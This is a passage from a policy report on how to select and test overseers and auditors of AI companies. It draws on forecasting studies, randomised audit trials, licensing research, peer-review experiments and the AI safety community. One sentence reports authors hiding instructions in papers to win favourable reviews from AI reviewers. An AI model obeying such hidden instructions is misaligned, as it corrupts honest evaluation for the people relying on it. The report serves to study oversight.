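So testing probably helps, though less than the first comparisons implied. An appointing board can use even a short test to identify candidates whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 40% of the time, and such candidates seem to be common among respected experts.

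### AI specialists and superforecasters

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute has run the most direct comparison of status and track record on AI risk. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or pandemics. They made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to persuade one another.

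Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most sharply about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute has since scored forecasts on the 38 questions with known outcomes. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own field. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between the two groups.

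On AI, both groups had expected slower progress than happened, especially the superforecasters.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
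| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This may be evidence for the value of specialist knowledge, but the specialists also expected more than the superforecasters did from green technology, and there they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect a lot from whatever technology they study, and in AI that expectation happened to be right.

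### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month and should run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

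A person's profession was a poor guide to their forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* reports 408 comparisons between the expert groups in the first three surveys, of which 7.8% showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Experts disagreed mainly with others in their own group. Asked what share of sales from newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50%, and the most pessimistic quarter said 10% or less. A board that appoints one economist and one computer scientist may therefore not get two different views of AI.

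By spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect on society than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had raised their expectations about twice as much, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel also forecast how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI models would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

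The survey most relevant to oversight, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), closed on 10 June. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 70% from the median superforecaster and 35% from the public. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

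The most recent survey, in June and July, was mostly about benefits, such as life expectancy in 2100. Nobody will be able to score those answers for a very long time.

Even careful researchers can misread such numbers. The institute first reported that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of events. As titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute corrected its wording.

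### Forecasting is not overseeing

All of these studies are open to the objection that they test forecasting, which is not an overseer's job. She reads a company's safety report and asks whether the tests support its conclusions, what the company left out, and whether to object. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat the no-change rule, but that rule can't be used to audit a safety report.

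Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to rare catastrophes either. In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, so the institute could not say whose estimates of extinction risk deserved more trust, and the AI questions that resolve in 2030 may not help much. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

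Track records can also mislead when the event is rare. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. There is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. If that happens, the forecaster who underestimated the danger will have the better Brier score, 0.0001 against 0.0025 (lower is better).

Boards also have less reason than before to hire someone for forecasting skill alone. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were statistically tied with the best humans on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but its objection is fair.

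The result was also close in a live contest, which avoids this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to be significant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks it is unclear how well the AI systems will do on less conventional questions, such as what would follow if some other event happened first.

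A forecasting test is still useful for checking whether a candidate knows the limits of her knowledge. The best questions would be close to the job, such as whether an outside team will get past a named safeguard within a month. A candidate who is often wrong when she is 95% sure will probably be overconfident when she judges a safety report too.

### Finding planted faults

A more direct test would give candidates a safety report in which examiners have planted faults. One conclusion might rest on a test of an earlier version of the model. Another might be that a safeguard always works, based only on a few dozen blocked requests. Finding such faults largely meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill.

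The report must also contain plenty of sound work, or a candidate could pass by objecting to everything. For example, the report could make 50 claims, ten of them faulty.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Sound claims flagged, out of 40 | 24 | 2 |
| Share of flags that were right | 9 / 33 = 27% | 7 / 9 = 78% |

Candidate A finds more faults, but a company would soon learn to ignore her. Candidate B misses three faults, which could be disastrous if one of them hid a dangerous ability. Before it sees the marks, a board has to decide which kind of mistake it fears more. It may decide differently for an auditor with weeks to follow up each flag than for a director with one vote.

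Expert status may not predict skill at checking work for errors very well. In *Don't overthink it*, researchers asked people to find errors in diagrams of business processes, some of which had no errors. High-performing experts were better than weaker experts at recognising the correct diagrams, but did not find errors more often. A test that used only faulty diagrams would not have shown this difference.

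Burgman and colleagues suggested that the people who need expert judgement should write the test, drawing the answers from unpublished data, past cases and data from other places. Examiners in AI risk could use old safety reports whose mistakes came to light later, but they would have to disguise the reports because candidates may have read about the famous ones. Experts may be less reluctant to be tested than expected, since only one of the 124 people in the workshops refused to share their estimates.

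Candidates can only find faults that an examiner has thought to plant, so a good mark is weaker evidence that they would spot new kinds of failure. It also doesn't show whether a candidate would stand by a finding under pressure. Examiners could test that in a second round. Someone playing the company's head of safety would dispute two of the candidate's flags, one right and one wrong, with equal confidence, and a good overseer would withdraw only the wrong one.

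## Whether licences and auditor independence improve results

An overseer who finds a fault may leave it out of her report, especially if the company she is checking chose her and pays her. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial there that changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid.

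### Qualified auditors, false readings

The auditors already had credentials. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit an annual audit by a certified firm, so the certificate served as a licence. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. The state regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports.

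But each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system:

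1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss the auditor.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for honest work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
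4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
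| Rechecked readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit according to auditors, compared with rechecks (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some auditors were clearly still shading their numbers.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of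 readings, the effect shrank to 0.11, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Incentives more than skill

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The staff it sent to each kind of plant had the same degrees, so a difference in skill can't explain this.

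The trial therefore shows how to get honest reports from people who already know how to take a water sample, but it didn't compare skilled auditors with unskilled ones. The degree requirements may have been necessary, since an honest team that couldn't run the laboratory tests would also have filed wrong numbers.

The trial also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because each plant got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change. A legislature that copied only the random assignment,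 or only the common pool, could not count on the same results.

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors standard across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed cost. India's national rules of August 2025 also combine the two approaches, with an official agency certifying auditors and a randomised process assigning their work, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

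### When Italian mayors lost their choice of auditor

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who appoints the auditor. Mayors used to choose the accountants who reviewed their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced that choice with a random draw, which took effect in each town when the current auditor's term ran out, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that were still waiting. The expiry dates were unrelated to the towns' finances, so the comparison is fair.

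Before the reform, 57% of auditors were reappointed for a second term and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures fell to 1%. Towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax. The national government wanted these results, but a resident might have preferred a lower tax bill.

Besides changing who appointed the auditors, the reform let thousands of new auditors into the pool and set minimum experience for auditors of towns with more than 5,000 people. In smaller towns, most of the gains came where the draw produced a newcomer, who had no municipal experience but as much private-sector accounting experience as the incumbents. Larger towns, which had to take experienced auditors, improved too. In a later summary, Vannutelli reports that the gains were largest where mayors were most likely to have captured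 their auditors, but also increased with the auditors' expertise. Skill seems to matter as well, at least once the person being audited no longer picks the auditor.

### What licensing does to prices and quality

A licence limits whom a client may choose, but the client usually still makes the choice. Licensing laws cover the occupations of nearly 30% of American workers. Most economists who have studied these laws find that stricter rules raise prices, and few find that they raise quality. Morris Kleiner, a leading researcher on licensing, concludes that it has brought "little improvement to service quality, health, and safety". The Mackinac Center, a think tank that wants states to repeal many licences, quotes him with approval.

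*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020), one of the most detailed studies, analysed more than a million requests on an American website for hiring plumbers, painters and similar tradespeople. The site took a few days to verify each licence, so the researchers could compare how often customers hired the same person just before and just after a "licensed" badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference, whereas a first customer review did.

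The study also compared states with stricter and looser licensing rules. A plumber in Rhode Island must be at least 22, have five years' experience and pass two exams, while a painting contractor in Massachusetts only has to pay $250. These requirements are about two standard deviations apart on the study's scale of strictness. Rules that were one standard deviation stricter were associated with 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices, but not with better customer ratings or customers returning more often.

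States choose their own rules, so selection could explain part of this. A state might have tightened its rules because it had many bad plumbers. The rules could then have helped, even if the state still looked no better than its neighbours. Farronato and colleagues controlled for location, type of service and details of the job, which makes the comparison fairer but can't rule this out.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license more than others. They estimate that licensing reduces the value workers and consumers get from an occupation by about 12%. Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which suggests they saw some gain in quality, but this offset only 80% of the price increase. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* points out that the method is of little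 use for judging licensing in medicine or law, because every state licenses them.

Members of an occupation also lobby for it to be licensed. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) found that a state became more likely to regulate an occupation once its members had formed a professional association. The paper concludes that public and private interests both helped licensing to spread, so an association's support for a licence is weak evidence of whether the licence serves the public.

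### Board-certified doctors

Doctors in the United States need a licence to practise, but certification by a specialty board is voluntary. Researchers can therefore compare licensed doctors who are certified with those who are not. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* reviews three such comparisons, all of which included heart-attack patients.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
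|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Care and 30-day deaths among 101,251 Medicare patients | Certified doctors more often met standards of care, such as giving aspirin, but had no fewer deaths |
| Norcini and colleagues | Deaths among patients of family doctors, internists and cardiologists | Fewer deaths among certified doctors' patients |
| Kelly and Hellinger | Deaths among three groups of heart patients in hospital | 3.1% fewer deaths among heart-attack patients who had no surgery; no difference in the two groups who had bypass surgery or catheterisation |

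None of these studies assigned patients to doctors at random, so certified doctors may have worked in better hospitals or treated healthier people. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of doctors' scores in the American licensing examinations, differences between hospitals accounted for 12% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, and differences between doctors for 5%.

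*Significance of the board-certified surgeon systems and clinical practice guideline adherence*, a Japanese survey of surgical departments, found lower death rates after operations in departments with a board-certified oesophageal surgeon. But these surgeons may prefer to work in large, experienced departments, and that could explain the difference.

Even if selection explains why certified doctors get better results, the certificate is still a useful signal to employers, of the kind Spence described, when better doctors are more likely to get certified. It may not help a hospital decide whom to hire if the results are better only because better hospitals attract certified doctors.

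### When clients can't judge the work

Defenders of licensing can reply that the case for it is stronger in AI auditing than in house painting, because most directors can't check an AI evaluation themselves and the public would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. If clients can't tell good work from bad, they won't pay extra for good work, and careful providers may leave the market. The economist Hayne Leland argued in 1979 that a minimum standard can prevent this. Clients have even less reason to pay for quality if bad work mostly harms other people.

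The home-services study barely tests this argument, because customers can see whether a sink still leaks and can warn others in online reviews. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that ratings would miss a roofer's hidden safety shortcuts, harm to people other than the customer, and rare but serious mistakes. Medicine is a better test because patients are poor judges of treatment, and the heart-attack studies lean slightly in favour of certification. But every doctor in those studies was licensed, so they can't show the effect of licensing.

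Under Gujarat's old system, auditors had to be certified and the harm fell on the public, but audit reports were still unreliable. Many of the plants wanted a lenient auditor and knew how to find one, whereas the argument for licensing depends on clients wanting good work and being unable to identify it. When the harm falls on other people, licensing keeps out unqualified auditors, but clients can still hire the most lenient auditor who has a licence.

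A regulator can also take a licence away. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in the new system may have been more honest partly because they had more to lose if they were struck off. The regulator had that power under the old system too, but without rechecks it had little proof to act on.

### From 473 factories to a few AI companies

Auditors skew their reports in favour of the company they audit when that company chooses and pays them, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. Psychologists have argued that honest auditors can do this too, because people deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try.

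Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the trial's first year, 42 audit firms, but only six companies signed the White House accord. An auditor randomly assigned to one of the six would still expect to deal with all of them again, and might hope for consulting work or a job. Random assignment could also send a cybersecurity firm to judge a biology test. Choosing at random within each specialism would prevent that, but might leave only one or two eligible auditors.

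Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor would. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but that in the United States this has not kept reports reliable without regulatory oversight. An auditor paid by only a few large clients also can't easily afford to lose one. Brundage and colleagues point out that work outside frontier AI would make a firm less dependent on any single client.

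Licensing could also do more harm in AI auditing. Losing 2.2% of quotes hardly matters to someone who needs a painter, but if only four firms can audit a frontier model, a rule that excludes one of them removes a quarter of the available auditors.

Rechecking may carry over to AI better, because it doesn't require many companies. Suppose an AI audit report makes 50 claims and a second team rechecks ten of them, chosen at random. If five claims are false, the second team has a 69% chance of checking at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 20%, so the team should always recheck the claims on which a release depends.

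The second team would need access to the same version of the model, and some claims can't be checked by measurement the way a pollution reading can. Two honest experts may disagree, for example, about whether a safeguard is adequate. For such claims, a regulator could use an idea that Duflo and colleagues take from economic theory and change something at random to see whether the auditor reports it. With a company's cooperation, the regulator could plant a fault in the evidence for a real audit, as an examiner would in a test for candidates.

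## Publications and peer reputation in AI safety

Most boards will choose an auditor by reading candidates' publication lists and asking other researchers about the candidates, rather than by testing them on an audit with planted faults. Both methods rely on researchers judging one another's work well. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether they do.

### Two committees, the same papers

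In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examines the results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers, without telling the reviewers.

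| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| One accepted and the other rejected | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 figure is rough, because each committee accepted only about 40 papers.

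Acceptance is still some evidence of a paper's quality. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. But luck has a large effect on a short publication list. If a researcher submits four papers that each have an even chance, there is a 31% chance that the conference will accept at most one and a 31% chance that it will accept at least three. A board that prefers a young candidate with three papers to one with a single paper may be rewarding luck.

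Special honours are even less reliable. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, and again they agreed on only three. Flagging is closer to an overseer's job than scoring is, although reviewers were unsure which papers to flag.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in review scores, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. The correlation between scores and later citations was 0.05 among 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

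They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones. That may be slightly harsh, since accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to see within such a narrow range. Citations also measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong. But they seem right to warn against judging individual researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, which some companies had begun to do in performance reviews.

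Reviewing has probably not become more careful since. In 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that overworked academics were increasingly using ChatGPT to do their reviews. ICML, another major machine-learning conference, condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win favourable reviews from AI models.

Human reviewers who do the work themselves still disagree. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 pairs of research proposals, each with one proposal written by an AI model and one drawn from a published paper. All three gave the same answer for only 5% to 12% of the pairs, depending on which quality they were judging. Three people choosing at random between "first", "second" and "equal" would all agree 11%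 of the time. The proposals may have been about equally good, but a board choosing between two strong candidates would face the same difficulty.

### Work that never becomes a paper

A short publication list may also mean that a candidate's employer kept her work private. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering. He said this review affected which projects people took on. A second former employee, a researcher, said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. These are two people's accounts of one company, but if they are typical, company researchers' published work will look more reassuring than what the researchers know.

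Other researchers skip conferences by choice. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Many safety researchers publish on LessWrong, a web forum, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where replies come within days. A board can read these posts and the criticism below them, but it can't rely on the forum to have checked them. Membership of the Alignment Forum also depends partly on the trust of existing members.

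Some groups have kept their research secret because they feared it would help companies build more powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI risk researcher, criticised this in McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Secret research gets little outside feedback, and a group with impressive results would be more tempted to share them, so secrecy may be a sign of weak work. This suspicion is reasonable for an independent research group but not for an auditor, who has usually promised her client confidentiality.

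Audit and governance work seldom produces papers. An auditor's best work may be a confidential report that leads a company to delay a release, and a regulator's may be a rule that companies can't easily evade. Neither would help a candidate if a board ranked candidates by citations.

Even a count of someone's safety papers depends on how safety is defined. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort papers into ethics, safety and other work. It defined safety more narrowly than an earlier classification of papers from overlapping venues, which included research on robustness (whether a model keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions) and on explaining models' decisions. A robustness specialist could therefore have thirty safety papers under the earlier classification but none under the later one.

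### Safety researchers judging safety research

The NeurIPS experiments covered all of machine learning. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked specifically at AI safety. They wanted to know whether AI models can tell good safety research from bad, so they first had to find out how much human researchers agree.

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set alone and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked whether a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

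| Judgements compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

(These figures are for proposals that answered the same question. The last one comes from only about 20 comparisons.)

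Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, and strong confidence alone increased it only a little, but people who were still very confident after discussing a proposal tended to agree with others.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, including many that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's judgments 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested matched those judgments 60% of the time.

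The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More often, they expected different results from a technique or from future AI systems (23%), or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). More careful reading would fix the misreadings, but careful readers can still disagree about what future AI systems will do.

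The judges also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and some proposals were outside their specialties. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion with so few resources.

When a board asks safety researchers to choose between two candidates they know only slightly, it should probably expect a figure closer to 53% than to 77%, because the higher figure leaves out the hard cases. Referees who have worked with a candidate for years know far more than a person can learn in six minutes, but nobody has run the same test on people.

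Low agreement doesn't make each judge useless. Suppose that there is a right answer and that each judge independently finds it with probability a. Two judges then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 53% would mean that each judge is right about 62% of the time, and that a majority of nine would be right about 78% of the time. These estimates are generous, because 53% is barely distinguishable from chance, but they are a reason to ask nine people separately rather than two.

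The calculation fails if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, because they will then agree more often without being more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate this with two imaginary committees that accept papers based on their number of references, and so would agree perfectly while choosing badly. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten judges from one safety fellowship and one research centre, so some of their agreement may come from similar training.

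An employer can also test research judgement directly. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, describes one such test in *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* About 394 of some 600 applicants at one stage evaluated a hypothetical research direction, and markers sorted the applicants into tiers. Markers could label applicants "Cheated" if they had misused AI tools, so a board that uses a similar test should supervise candidates while they take it.

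### Whom the field counts as an expert

For his survey, Field defined an AI expert as anyone with one peer-reviewed paper or a year of professional experience in machine learning. He drew most of his sample from NeurIPS authors. Many experts by that standard know little about overseeing AI. When asked about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 58% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

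Only 15% of those who knew the term agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suspects that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. It could also be that people who already worry about AI read more about it. His experiment slightly favours the second explanation, because reading a short passage on AI risk hardly changed anyone's mind, though a short passage is a weak test.

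Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. In 2024, the research group AI Impacts published a much larger survey of machine-learning authors, which found a similar spread. According to McLean, its 2,704 respondents gave a median chance of 5% that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Field notes that about 40% of that survey's respondents put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Both surveys predate much of the recent progress in AI, but it is probably still easy to find well-published researchers who call the risk negligible and others who call it urgent.

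People inside AI safety disagree too, as McLean found when he interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven largely accepted the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over the world, and two rejected it. Six named mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, as the most promising research, while two were against it. McLean chose people partly for their diverse opinions and interviewed nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, so these counts don't measure how common each view is in the field.

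His interviewees also criticized how the field forms its opinions. Eight thought it too insular. Four thought its members should think for themselves more and were too quick to adopt the views of a few leaders, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If he was right, some referees will sincerely present a borrowed opinion as their own, and a board will mistake it for an independent endorsement.

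### A small community with shared funders

Sociologists and journalists have described where this closeness comes from. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups formed around effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), concern for the long-term future, and the study of threats to human survival.

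Ahmed and colleagues found that four activities hold the community together: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read about AI risk in a university club, take careers advice from the same movement, join an AI company, and then discuss her work on the forums where she first heard of the problem. Money helped the community grow. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, financed the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants to many of the community's organisations in 2022 until his exchange went bankrupt later that year.

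Other donors have continued to give. By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Staff move between the same few places. METR, for example, has hired people from AI companies and from organisations with ties to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving.

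Personal connections also affect hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. Hiring acquaintances saves a small research team time, but it tends to exclude good candidates outside its network, including most auditors and regulators.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets the work of Ahmed and colleagues as showing that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and document how they checked their claims, so that outsiders can challenge them. A board could then also pay an outsider to check a candidate's work.

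The community has a good reply to some of this criticism. Until recently, most academics thought that work on existential risk was "very fringe", as David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer. People who wanted to do it had few potential colleagues and donors, so they would naturally know one another. Shared views don't prove groupthink either. Epidemiologists also share journals and funders, and they agree that vaccines work because they have seen the same evidence.

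Outsiders' opinions can help test whether safety researchers agree because of the evidence or because they influence one another. In Field's survey, where fewer than one in ten respondents worked on safety, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought that people overstate those risks. Many outsiders therefore share the safety community's view that the subject deserves attention, but far fewer seem to share its estimate of the danger. Safety researchers may differ from outsiders because they know more, because of the kind of people who join the community, or both.

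Before appointing someone, a board can ask for at least one referee who has never shared an employer or a funder with the candidate, such as a security engineer or an academic critic. This referee may know less about AI safety but is less likely to repeat what the other referees have heard.

### What each marker can establish

Publications and reputation are better evidence of some things than of others.

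| What the board sees | Research ability | Familiarity with AI safety | Skill at oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a selective conference | Weak evidence | None, unless the paper is about safety | None |
| Many papers over several years | Good evidence | Depends on their subject | Very little |
| Forum posts with detailed replies | Some, if a specialist checks them | Good evidence | Very little |
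| A good name among safety researchers | Weak, unless many judges know the work | Good evidence | Very little |
| A published critique that found a real fault in someone else's test | Good evidence | Good evidence on that kind of test | Some |

Of these publications, only the critique resembles an overseer's work, and few candidates will have written one. A critique shows that the candidate publicly pointed out a fault, perhaps in a rival's work, but not that she would report one to a paying client.

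Referees can help with that if the board asks about specific events. If asked "Is she well respected?", they may just repeat what everybody says. The board can instead ask something only a person who was there could answer, such as "When did she last find a mistake in a colleague's evaluation, and what did she do when he disputed it?"

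## How hospital infection control came to certify its practitioners

In the 1960s, American hospitals were starting to appoint people to prevent infections, but no school, examination or licence existed for the work. By the time of the first examination in 1983, federal researchers had collected the data for a large study of whether these people reduced infections. Nobody has yet done such a study of AI overseers.

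### A week's training

During the 1950s, staphylococcus bacteria that penicillin couldn't kill spread through hospitals, especially nurseries for newborns. Most hospitals didn't track infections. Dixon writes in *Control of Health-Care–Associated Infections, 1961–2011* that many hospitals saw themselves as "the doctor's workshop", and people judged a hospital by its doctors rather than by what happened to its patients.

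Infection control became a separate branch of nursing in Britain in 1960 and in the United States soon after, according to a timeline by APIC, the American professional association. Health departments didn't have enough staff to put a specialist in every hospital, so hospitals picked people they already employed, often ward nurses and laboratory workers. A staff doctor usually supervised them part-time, in many cases without pay. Few people in either role had more than cursory training in epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations.

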